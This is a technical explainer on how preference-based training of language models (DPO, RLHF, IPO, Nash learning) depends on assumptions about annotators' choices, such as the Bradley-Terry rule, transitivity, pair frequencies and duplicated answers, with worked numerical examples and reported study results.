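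Shirali and colleagues correct DPO using pairs of answers from the same person. A pooled choice rate depends on both the average reward gap and how much that gap varies between people, but DPO ignores the variation. For iced versus lukewarm, DPO's formula predicts a choice rate of 40% from the average rewards. The correction raises the prediction to 46%, which is the actual rate.

Shirali and colleagues also find an exact method for data in which every type of user judges every pair. It trains only on unanimous judgements, because the odds that everyone picks A rather than B depend on the sum of their reward gaps. This discards a lot of data, since the iced lover and the hot lover agree on iced against lukewarm only 19% of the time, and on iced against hot only 2% of the time. They prove that, with more than three types, a loss that depends on the answers only through the policy and the reference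 model can find the right policy only if it discards all disagreements.

If a developer knows which annotator made each comparison, they can fit a separate distribution for each person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that pairwise comparisons are then sufficient under their linear reward model, but the number of varied comparisons per person must grow with the number of parameters in the reward. No single annotator could answer enough questions to fit a large neural network, so practical methods have to share information between annotators.

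In a second experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users from four countries who each answered 32 survey questions, and gave the algorithm no country labels. The group models were more accurate than a single DPO model for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. Linking a person's answers makes groups easier to find, but these results provide little evidence that doing so improves predictions for everyone.

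Dumoulin and colleagues suggest using covariates, such as age or location, that predict an annotator's preferences. If every customer under 30 preferred iced coffee and everyone else preferred hot, age would remove the ambiguity. If age predicted taste only weakly, most of the mixture would remain within each age group. The developer must also know the covariate's value when the model is in use, or else choose how to combine the groups into one policy.

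### Is RLHF any safer?

Training a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. The Borda count theorem is about the reward model itself, which ordinary RLHF fits with the same single-annotator choice rule. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang observe that both RLHF and DPO assume one preference model, so it is unclear whether either satisfies users even on average.

The reinforcement learning step can also enlarge a small error in the rewards. The reward learned from the café's anonymous pairs is only 0.15 higher for lukewarm coffee than for the other two. With a uniform reference model, RLHF at β = 0.1 would serve lukewarm coffee 69% of the time, compared with 37% under preference matching. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, and so the same risk.

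Shirali and colleagues compared the two approaches on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They relabelled a public dialogue dataset with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous choices agreed with the users' average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and a DPO policy agreed on 67.4%. The reward model was much better at ranking answers, but the test didn't include the reinforcement learning step that would turn it into a policy. Training on unanimous judgements raised both figures by 4.3 points, to 93.9% and 71.7%. The researchers got these judgements by resampling the simulated users' choices on each pair until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real annotators.

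A separate reward model makes some remedies easier. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They used a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The drop correctly reflects hidden context in the combined data. On an unfamiliar dataset, a low value could equally come from careless annotators, because lasting disagreement can't be distinguished from noise without knowing who judged each pair.

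They also made the reward model more cautious by judging each answer by a score near the bottom of its distribution. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safety training. The cautious method reduced this to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This method suits conflicts between helpfulness and safety, where one side's objection should often be decisive. In the café, it would favour lukewarm coffee, since each of the other drinks has a customer who strongly dislikes it.

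When developers know which type of user made each choice, they can fit a reward model for each type, average the scores and train one policy on the result. Shirali and colleagues recommend this as a practical alternative to their unanimous-judgement method because it also uses the disagreements. Developers can train the policy with reinforcement learning, or with DPO on pairs relabelled using the average reward. The drawback is that each type needs its own reward model and enough comparisons to train it.

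## Whether people choose as the models assume

A single annotator can violate the Luce rule, and so can a mixed population whose members all follow it. Dumoulin and colleagues call the correct choice rule "essentially an empirical question" and offer the Luce rule as a reasonable hypothesis. For the rule to hold, the odds between two answers must not depend on which other answers are available, preferences must not be circular, and every answer must sometimes lose. The annotator must also be judging what the reward is meant to measure, and any of these conditions can fail without the others.

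### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Under Luce's axiom, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. The standard counterexample is a commuter who is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. A blue bus, identical except for its colour, then starts running on the same route. By IIA the odds between the car and the red bus stay even, and the commuter has no preference between the buses, so each option gets a third and the car's share falls from a half. A real commuter would presumably still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

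Text is full of such near-duplicates, and Xu and colleagues give the example of three guesses at someone's favourite pet, "dog", "cat" and "feline".

The consequences are severe when annotators choose among more than two answers. Xu and colleagues also tested RLHF and DPO on the simulated population described earlier, which is split 60 to 40 between two kinds of message. Both methods learn to produce the majority's kind when trained on pairs, but the minority's kind almost every time when trained on larger sets. Suppose a set contains two messages of the majority's kind and one of the minority's. The majority splits its choices evenly between its two messages, so the three are chosen 30%, 30% and 40% of the time, and a reward model that assumes IIA gives the highest reward to the minority's message.

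Xu and colleagues prove that the majority's kind loses whenever its share of the population is below its average share of the answers, counting only sets that contain both kinds. If the reference model produces the majority's kind with probability ζ and each set has k answers, this average share is

(ζ − ζ^k) / (1 − ζ^k − (1 − ζ)^k).

For pairs, the threshold a majority must exceed is always one half, so any majority is large enough. In the simulation, ζ was 0.8, which gives a threshold of 0.66 for sets of four, so a majority of 60% is too small.

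The researchers found the same reversal with real text. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5's answers were usually brief, and GPT-4's were more informative. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, and was told to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. The researchers trained a reward model on 800 choices in each of two formats. When each choice was between one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each choice was among one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%. The simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but those choices were split among the three, so each GPT-4 answer won only about 23%, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer.

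This was one prompt with no human annotators, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on either. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert such choices into several pairwise ones, but warn that this may have its own flaws. It wouldn't help here, because if the chosen answer counts as beating each of the other three, GPT-3.5's answers win 0.9 comparisons per question against GPT-4's and lose 0.7.

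Asking about pairs from the start avoids this failure, but similar answers can still cause trouble. Suppose an annotator picks poem A over poem C 52% of the time. A′ is poem A with a one-letter spelling mistake corrected, and the annotator picks A′ over A 95% of the time. Under the Luce rule the odds multiply, so A′ should beat C about 95% of the time. But one corrected letter probably wouldn't change the choice between two different poems so much, and 55% is more plausible. The table shows the best Bradley-Terry fit to these choices when all three pairs are equally common.

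| Comparison | Annotator | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A′ over A | 95% | 80% |
| A′ over C | 55% | 70% |
| A over C | 52% | 37% |

The fit ranks A below C, although the annotator slightly prefers A, because A has lost so often to its corrected version, A′. A developer who only wants the best answer loses little, since A′ still comes first. The failure is more basic for density estimation, because interpreting p*(x) as the probability of picking x from all possible answers depends entirely on IIA, and here no p* reproduces even the pairwise choices.

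Under a weaker assumption, utilities are still noisy, but similar answers can share their noise. If whatever makes the annotator like A on a given day also makes them like A′, the correction can decide the first comparison without deciding the second. But a developer must then estimate how the noise is correlated, which may not be possible from pairwise comparisons alone.

### Preferences that run in a circle

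The Luce rule also implies that preferences are transitive, a property that has a weak and a strong version. Suppose A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two win rates. The annotator with the poems satisfies the weak version but not the strong one, since A′ beats C only 55% of the time.

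People can violate even the weak version by ignoring small differences. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky asked people to choose between pairs of gambles from a series in which each gamble had a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the last. Some participants chose the larger prize when the gambles were adjacent in the series, because the chances looked alike, but chose the better chance when the gambles were far apart, so their choices formed a cycle. Tversky had selected participants who showed this tendency in a preliminary session, so the experiment is evidence that such cycles occur, but not that they are common. An annotator could produce a cycle by preferring the clearer of two answers when both seem about equally accurate, and the more accurate one when the gap in accuracy is large.

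It is hard to show that an annotator's choices contain no cycles. Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that the usual tests assume choices are transitive, and failing to reject an assumption is not evidence for it. Toyoda's test instead assumes that choices are intransitive and measures how badly the best-fitting intransitive probabilities match the data. For the three answers used throughout, with win rates of 67%, 75% and 86%, about a dozen comparisons of each pair would be enough to reject intransitivity at the 5% level if the observed rates matched the true ones. If every pair split 55 to 45, it would take about 420, and few preference datasets repeat a pair that often. Rejecting intransitivity would also establish only weak stochastic transitivity, which is a much weaker condition than Bradley-Terry assumes.

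Language models are easier to question repeatedly than people, and two papers from 2026 measure transitivity in their choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compares the number and size of violations of strong transitivity with what independent noise around a single ranking would produce. Violations were significantly larger for every combination of model and dataset tested. The paper attributes strong transitivity to all random utility models, but shared noise can break it, as in the example of the poems. The tests rule out only models that combine a single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise, which include Bradley-Terry.

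*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) counts cycles in the choices of 20 models and finds fewer in more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.67 on a set of questions from Quora. Some cycles result simply from the order of the answers. A model that always picks the first answer will choose A over B, B over C and C over A if the answers appear in those orders. Excluding models with strong position biases left 14 and weakened the correlation to −0.60. The corresponding rank correlation was −0.43 and no longer statistically significant.

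These results matter for preference training because developers often use language models as judges in place of human annotators. The results do not measure human choices, and a model's cycles may have different causes from a person's. But they give developers who use AI judges a reason to ask each question in both orders.

When preferences are cyclic, p* doesn't exist, and a reward model must rank at least one pair wrongly. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward function ranks every pair correctly, giving the more often preferred answer the higher score, if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. Assuming no cycles is much weaker than assuming the Luce rule. The annotator with the poems, for example, has no cycle, and rewards of 2 for A′, 1 for A and 0 for C give the correct order.

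A reward that captures only the order of the answers is enough to find the top answer, but it does not determine the KL-penalised policy. Doubling every reward preserves the order, but in the three-answer example at β = 1 it raises A's probability from 0.46 to 0.69. The order constrains p* even less, because distributions as different as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.98, 0.011, 0.009) have the same order.

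### General preference models and Nash learning

Developers can accommodate cycles by giving up scores for single answers. A general preference model takes two answers and predicts which one wins. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes an efficient version, called GPM, which represents answers as vectors and combines them with a skew-symmetric formula, meaning that swapping the answers reverses the sign. In the simplest case each answer has two coordinates, and

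P(A chosen over B) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁).

If every answer's second coordinate is 1, the probability that answer a beats answer b becomes σ(a₁ − b₁), which is the Bradley-Terry model. If three answers are vectors of equal length pointing 120 degrees apart, each beats the next, so the preferences form a cycle. The number of calculations grows in proportion to the number of answers rather than the number of pairs.

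Without a reward, reinforcement learning has nothing to maximise in the usual way. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the alternative of fitting the preference model by maximum likelihood and then looking for a Nash equilibrium. In this game, two policies each produce an answer, and the preferred answer wins. At equilibrium, neither policy can improve its chance of winning by changing, so no other policy beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

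For example, suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy answers A and B with probability 1/6 each and C with probability 2/3. It favors C even though A has a higher average win rate against its two rivals (65%, compared with 50% for C). This makes strategic sense, because a policy that often answered A would lose to one that answered C. It is less clear that users want this, since they judge answers by their own needs, not against a rival policy's output.

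The equilibrium also doesn't preserve variety when there is no cycle. If A beats every other answer 51% of the time, the equilibrium policy always answers A, as a reward-maximising policy would. Nash learning removes an assumption about the annotator, but its policy's probabilities come from solving a game, so they don't provide the estimate of people's preferences that density estimation was meant to give.

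### When one answer always wins

The Luce rule with positive probabilities also requires every answer to lose sometimes. If A always beats B, the fitted gap in reward grows without limit. A perfectly consistent annotator, who always ranks A above B and B above C, is therefore the worst case for density estimation, because no distribution represents that order. Always choosing A would require p* = (1, 0, 0), and the Luce rule then gives 0/0 for the choice between B and C.

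When A always beats B, DPO drives B's probability to zero at every β, as noted earlier. Gheshlaghi Azar, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, place DPO and RLHF in a wider family that makes the cause visible. Every member of the family maximises

E[Ψ(P(x beats x′))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x comes from the policy, x′ comes from a fixed distribution of opponents, and Ψ is a non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), and the annotator follows Bradley-Terry, then Ψ equals r(x) − r(x′). Averaging over opponents leaves r(x) minus a constant, which gives the usual RLHF objective. But the log-odds have no upper limit. They rise from 4.6 to 6.9 as the win rate goes from 99% to 99.9%, and to infinity at 100%, where they overwhelm any KL penalty.

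IPO, whose squared loss appeared earlier, sets Ψ(P) = P. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(x) exp(W(x)/τ), where W(x) is x's average win rate. Since W lies between 0 and 1, training can't multiply the odds between two answers by more than exp(1/τ).

Minimizing the squared loss gives this policy without reinforcement learning. For each record, the loss is smallest when the winner's log-ratio exceeds the loser's by 1/(2τ). If A wins a fraction p of its comparisons with B, the average loss over those comparisons is smallest when A's log-ratio exceeds B's by (p − 1/2)/τ. The next table shows the resulting probability of A when A and B are the only answers, the reference model gives them equal probability, and β = τ = 0.5.

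| How often A beats B | DPO gives A | IPO gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 90% | 62% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 69% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 72.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 73.1% |

β and τ aren't on the same scale, and a smaller τ would make IPO's policy sharper, but some ceiling remains for every positive τ. The ceiling is helpful when a win rate of 100% comes from having a single comparison of each pair, which is the usual situation. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also suspect that a separate reward model limits the damage in RLHF, because a fitted network rarely reaches infinite rewards, and that DPO loses this protection by removing it.

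The ceiling is a drawback when the annotator really is certain. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that IPO aims for a fixed margin above the reference model's log-ratio. Suppose the reference model gives a wrong answer 20 times the probability of the right one, and annotators always choose the right one. At τ = 0.5, IPO raises the odds of the right answer by a factor of e, about 2.7, so the trained model still prefers the wrong answer by more than 7 to 1. IPO also barely distinguishes an answer that loses 1% of the time from one that never loses, which matters if the 1% are dangerous errors. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO limits how far the ratio between two compared answers can move from the reference ratio, but not how far each answer's own probability can move.

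IPO assumes very little about people. It needs no account of how they choose, only the judgement that a high average win rate is worth having. It remains well defined when preferences are cyclic. In the symmetrical cycle from earlier, with pairs drawn uniformly, all three answers have the same average win rate, so the policy stays at the reference model. But the only evidence Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues gave that IPO outperforms DPO came from illustrative examples.

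### What the annotator is judging

An annotator can follow the Luce rule exactly and still mislead the developer by judging something other than what the reward is meant to measure. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives an example with two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape gives the second clip the lower total reward, yet most people would say it shows better driving. Their judgement reflects regret, the amount by which the decisions in a clip fell short of the best possible ones. The best evidence that annotators can mislead developers in this way comes from behaviour in a simple game.

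To measure this, the researchers taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid of 100 cells. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because they had set the rewards, they could compute each theory's predictions, fitting only the scale of the rewards.

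| Theory | Average loss on held-out choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Total reward in the clip | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the choices better than total reward, but neither predicted them well. Regret's loss of 0.57 corresponds roughly to giving people's actual choices a probability of 57%, compared with 54% for total reward. Part of the remaining loss comes from participants who had no preference between two clips. In a more direct test, with the difference in total reward held fixed, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van ended better placed than it had started.

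Confusing the two quantities can reverse the goal. Suppose an agent loses one point for each step towards a destination. If all clips have the same length, adding two points to every step leaves the differences in total reward the same, so a developer who assumes that people compare totals can't tell whether each step loses or gains a point. If each step gains a point, the best policy is to wander and never arrive. In density terms, the developer would recover a distribution over clips correctly but misread its logarithm as a sum of rewards.

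The regret assumption differs from the total-reward assumption but is no weaker. It keeps the Luce rule and also requires that people can recognise good decisions. It is less relevant to single answers from a language model, because the two theories agree when both clips start from the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if nothing follows them. In longer conversations, the theories can differ. An annotator might prefer a clarifying question to a hasty answer because it can lead to a better answer later, even if the question itself is of little use.

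### How far a small error spreads

No choice rule will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error distorts the reward. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap in reward is the log-odds of the choice. If the assumed choice probability is wrong by a small amount ε, the inferred gap is wrong by about

ε / (P(1 − P)).

An error of ε in the rule produces an error in the reward of 4ε at P = 0.5 and about 101ε at P = 0.99. The error in the reward is therefore at most proportional to the error in the rule as long as choice probabilities stay well away from 0 and 1, but it has no such limit near those extremes.

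Suppose an annotator follows the Luce rule but clicks the wrong button once in a hundred times. A true gap of 1 then looks like 0.98, but a true gap of 7 looks like 4.5, so the developer infers a ratio of about 91 between two values of p* when the true ratio is about 1,100. Rare slips leave the ranking unchanged but make the worst answers look far more acceptable than they are. A KL-penalised policy divides the gap by β, so at β = 0.1 the error of 2.5 becomes an error of 25 in the log-odds.

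*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that, with randomly chosen pairs, any departure from Bradley-Terry, however small, raises the number of comparisons needed for n answers from the order of n log n to the order of n²/ε², where ε is the size of the departure. This is a weak reason to worry, because the second expression grows as the departure shrinks. It behaves like the number of comparisons needed to learn the departure itself, which a developer may not need to learn. The paper also converts annotators' level of agreement into a departure of 0.08, but people who follow Bradley-Terry perfectly will often disagree when two answers are close in quality.

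### What a wrong rule can still get right

Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when pairs are chosen uniformly at random, the fitted reward ranks answers by their average win rate. If choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and A beats B more often than not, then A also does at least as well as B against any other answer. A therefore has a higher average win rate than B, so the fitted ranking is correct even if the Luce rule is false.

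Suppose the noise in an annotator's utilities follows a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 for the difference between two answers. A utility gap of 1 then gives a win rate of 84%, and a gap of 2 gives 98%. The corresponding log-odds are 1.67 and 3.76. No p* fits these exactly, because two steps of 1.67 add up to only 3.34, but the fit still ranks every answer correctly. This defence fails in the example of the poems, because those choices violate strong transitivity and the fit reverses A and C.

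The harm done by a wrong choice rule depends on how the developer uses the fitted model. Picking the top answer requires only that the rewards rank the answers correctly, while a KL-penalised policy also requires correct gaps between rewards. Matching preferences is the most demanding use, because the gaps must be correct as log-probabilities. Evidence against the Luce rule is therefore a stronger objection to preference matching than to reward maximisation, although both start from the same fitted model.

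Stating the rule openly at least lets a developer check it. Ordinary reward modelling relies on Bradley-Terry just as much, but calling its output a reward makes it easy to forget that the score depends on a theory of choice. Dumoulin and colleagues accept that such a theory is difficult to verify, and advise developers to draw on mathematical psychology and to suspect the behavioural assumption when a model fails to learn from comparisons. A practical test, used in the delivery experiment, is to fit rival rules and compare their predictions on choices held back from training. For text, a developer could compare Bradley-Terry with a general preference model in this way without knowing anyone's true preferences. If the general model predicted choices clearly better, that would be evidence against every rule that gives each answer a single score and passes the difference through σ, including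 every PBDE.

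## How the choice of pairs and strategic answers move the optimum

The designer of the loss function chooses f and g, but someone else may choose which pairs the annotators see, and the annotators choose how to answer. Changing the pairs or the answers can change the trained policy, even with the same loss function and unlimited data.

### Pair frequencies as weights

How often each pair appears does not change the best policy if the choice rule is correct, the model is flexible enough, and the comparisons link all the answers. If no available policy fits every pair, reducing errors on some pairs increases errors on others, and the proposal distribution q determines which errors get the most weight in training.

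Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work this out for DPO. A policy π implies the reward β log(π(x) / π_ref(x)), and a network with limited parameters can imply only some reward functions. Suppose the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model with a true reward r*, and n(x, x′) is the number of comparisons between x and x′. Among the rewards the network can imply, DPO finds the one that minimises

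Σ n(x, x′) KL(P* ‖ P_r),

where P* is the true probability that x beats x′, P_r is the probability under the implied reward, and the sum runs over pairs. This is a weighted projection. DPO picks the available reward nearest to r*, and the pair counts define what "nearest" means.

The usual derivation of DPO rules this problem out by assumption, because it replaces the optimal policy π_β with the policy in training. That step is valid only if the network can represent π_β. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this condition standard and adopt it in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*. Gopalan and colleagues argue that it typically fails, because a language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer.

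### A policy that gets worse with unlimited data

Their example has three answers with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and produces the answers in the proportions

(e^θ, e^−θ, 1).

The reference model has θ = 0, so it gives each of the three answers probability 1/3, and its mean reward is 2. Changing θ can only favor answer 1 over answer 2 or the reverse. The implied rewards are (βθ, −βθ, 0) up to a constant, and no value of θ makes them match the true rewards.

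Suppose annotators compare only answers 1 and 3. The true reward gap between them is 1 and the implied gap is βθ, so DPO sets θ = 1/β. At β = 2, this gives θ = 0.5 and the policy (0.51, 0.19, 0.31). Answer 2, the best one, loses almost half its probability, and the mean reward falls to 1.88. The next table shows how the result depends on which pairs are compared. Its last row gives the policy in the same one-parameter family that maximises the true reward minus a KL penalty.

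| Pairs compared, β = 2 | θ | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 3 only | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.88 |
| 1 and 2 only | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.09 |
| 2 and 3 only | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 |
| All three equally | −0.21 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 2.08 |
| KL-penalised optimum | −0.33 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 2.13 |

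Comparing only answers 2 and 3 gives the highest mean reward, but the penalty for moving away from the reference model is larger than the gain in reward. After subtracting the penalty, this policy scores 1.89, below the reference model's 2.

The failure can also occur when the data include the other pairs. If those pairs split the remaining comparisons equally, θ is positive whenever comparisons of answers 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the data, and every positive θ gives a mean reward below 2. Every choice in the data is consistent with the true reward, and the reference model covers all three answers well, so neither noise nor poor coverage causes the failure.

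The example's model has one parameter, whereas a real network has billions. The example proves that DPO can lower the mean reward this way, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

### Why RLHF is supposed to avoid this, and AuxDPO

Two-stage RLHF fits the reward in a separate network, so the policy's limits don't distort it. If that network learns the true rewards, the second stage can't lower the mean reward below the reference model's. The reference model's KL penalty is zero, so its score on the penalised objective equals its mean reward. The best policy in the family scores at least as high after its penalty is subtracted, so its mean reward must be at least as high too.

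This argument requires an accurate reward model. A reward network that is too limited also performs a weighted projection, and one trained without answer 2 has to extrapolate that answer's reward. The advantage that Gopalan and colleagues claim for RLHF therefore depends on a premise like the one in *Beyond RLHF*, that rewards are easier to learn than policies.

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, keeps DPO's single stage but adds an adjustable offset to each answer's implied reward. Unrestricted offsets could account for every choice while leaving the policy where it started. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that, to a first approximation near the reference model, would not change the policy RLHF finds. In the example, these offsets raise answers 1 and 2 equally. The policy can make one of these answers more likely only by making the other less likely, so an equal bonus to both does not favor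 a change in either direction.

With an offset of 1.5 for answers 1 and 2 and none for answer 3, θ = −0.25 reproduces all three true gaps at β = 2. Because the fit is exact, the pair counts no longer affect the optimum. The resulting policy has a mean reward of 2.09, close to the 2.13 of the KL-penalised optimum, and the approximation improves as β grows. But the comparisons still have to link all three answers. If annotators compare only answers 1 and 3, θ = 0 fits their choices with an offset of 1, and any other θ fits equally well with a different offset.

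Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on three language models. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering subjects from law to chemistry. One set of models was trained on UltraFeedback, and the other on pairs of right and wrong answers to other MMLU-Pro questions. DPOP is a variant of DPO that discourages lowering the probability of preferred answers.

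| Training pairs | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO also did well on the two smaller models, although IPO gained more in one test of the 1-billion-parameter Llama. AuxDPO again performed significantly better than DPO when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights. This fits the theory, since a policy with fewer adjustable parameters can imply fewer rewards. The results don't establish that DPO's projection caused its lower scores, because AuxDPO's extra offsets could also help by absorbing mistaken labels. The main tests compare AuxDPO only with other direct methods, not with the two-stage RLHF it is meant to imitate.

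### Distortion: what a mixed population can lose

If the annotators disagree, the optimum depends on q even with a perfectly flexible network, because a single reward usually can't fit their pooled choices. Gölz and colleagues use distortion, a quantity from voting theory, to measure the possible damage. They take the highest average utility that any permitted policy could give users and divide it by the average utility of the policy a method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations, so 1 is perfect.

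Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and picks x over y with probability σ(b(u(x) − u(y))). The number b measures how consistently users choose. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e^−b) / (1 − e^−b),

even with unlimited users. When users pick their worst answer over their best 1% of the time, b is about 4.6 and this limit is 2.34. Nash learning, the method that looks for an equilibrium between two policies, reaches the limit exactly. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse. The table gives approximate values for large b.

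| How the pairs arise | RLHF and DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, no limit on KL divergence | Between b and b²/4 | b/2 |
| Independent draws that differ from the reference model, with a KL limit | Can grow exponentially with b | b/2 |
| Correlated draws, with some pairs much more common than others | No upper bound | b/2 |

An example shows how the exponential case arises. Suppose b = 6 and 99% of people give a favourite answer a utility of 1, a runner-up 1/6 and a niche answer 0. The other 1% give the niche answer 1 and the other two 0. The runner-up's average utility is 0.165, over sixteen times the niche answer's 0.01, and people pick it over the niche answer 72% of the time. But against the favourite, the runner-up wins 1.16% of comparisons and the niche answer wins 1.24%, because the 1% who prefer the niche answer almost always choose it. If nearly all the data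 compare one of these two answers with the favourite, the niche answer gets a higher reward than the runner-up.

This does no harm while the policy can produce the favourite. But if the reference model almost never produces the favourite, and the KL limit keeps the policy from learning to, RLHF puts nearly all the probability on the niche answer, even though the runner-up was available.

The two rewards in the example change places only with extreme data, in which comparisons of the niche answer with the favourite outnumber its comparisons with the runner-up by about 560 to 1. Many developers draw their pairs from the reference model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be in that case. Their results give a reason to avoid reusing comparisons collected from a very different model, but they don't estimate how much RLHF usually loses.

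Nash learning is robust to the choice of pairs because it uses each pair's win rate separately. Showing a pair more often makes the estimate of its win rate more precise but doesn't change the target. A reward model has to combine all the win rates into one score per answer, so pairs shown more often have more influence on the scores.

The same issue can affect public rankings of language models. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote, ranked the models with a Bradley-Terry fit and showed new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues warn that this sampling could rank a less useful model first, but they did not test whether this had happened.

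Nash learning's guarantee covers the population as a whole, so a subgroup can still do badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend this guarantee to every group in a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. They do this by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Part of this gain comes from serving different coffees to different groups, which ordinary Nash learning can't do.

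Their analysis also shows that the choice of pairs can change how much data is needed without moving the optimum. If each pair contains one answer from the current policy and one random alternative, the number of comparisons needed grows with m − 1, where m is the number of answers. With uniformly random pairs, it grows with m(m − 1)/2. For ten answers, these factors are 9 and 45. The guarantee is the same in both cases.

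### Duplicated answers

Someone who supplies answers can change the pair frequencies by adding copies of them, without changing the sampling procedure. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that ordinary reward fitting is vulnerable to this. Their proof uses three groups of annotators, each following the Bradley-Terry model with these weights.

| Answer | Group 1 (40%) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (30%) |
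|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Z | 1 | 100 | 10 |

When annotators see all pairs equally often, the fitted reward ranks answers by average win rate, counting a comparison of an answer with itself as half a win. In an example with three answers, X ranks first with 53%, followed by Y with 50% and Z with 47%. Y beats Z 64% of the time, while X beats Z only 45% of the time, so adding an exact copy of Z raises Y to 53% and lowers X to 51%. Y now ranks first, although nobody's opinion has changed. Someone can therefore promote an answer by adding copies of another answer that it beats.

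The effect depends on disagreement between groups. If one set of rewards fitted every pair exactly, adding copies would not change them, although each copy would still count separately in the normalised p*.

Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each answer by how distinctive it is. They represent answers as points in a space, and an answer's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other answer in the data. For answers at three corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9, 1) reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395, while the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The loss for each pair is multiplied by both answers' weights, so adding a near-duplicate has little effect on the fitted rewards. Their proof assumes that similar answers have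 similar rewards for every annotator.

Procaccia and colleagues tested this on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". They used a language model to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the ordinary loss, descriptions about romance received the highest average reward, but descriptions about art did after the researchers added near-duplicates. The weighted loss gave roughly the same rewards with and without the near-duplicates. The researchers say that the study doesn't show how common harmful duplicates are in practice.

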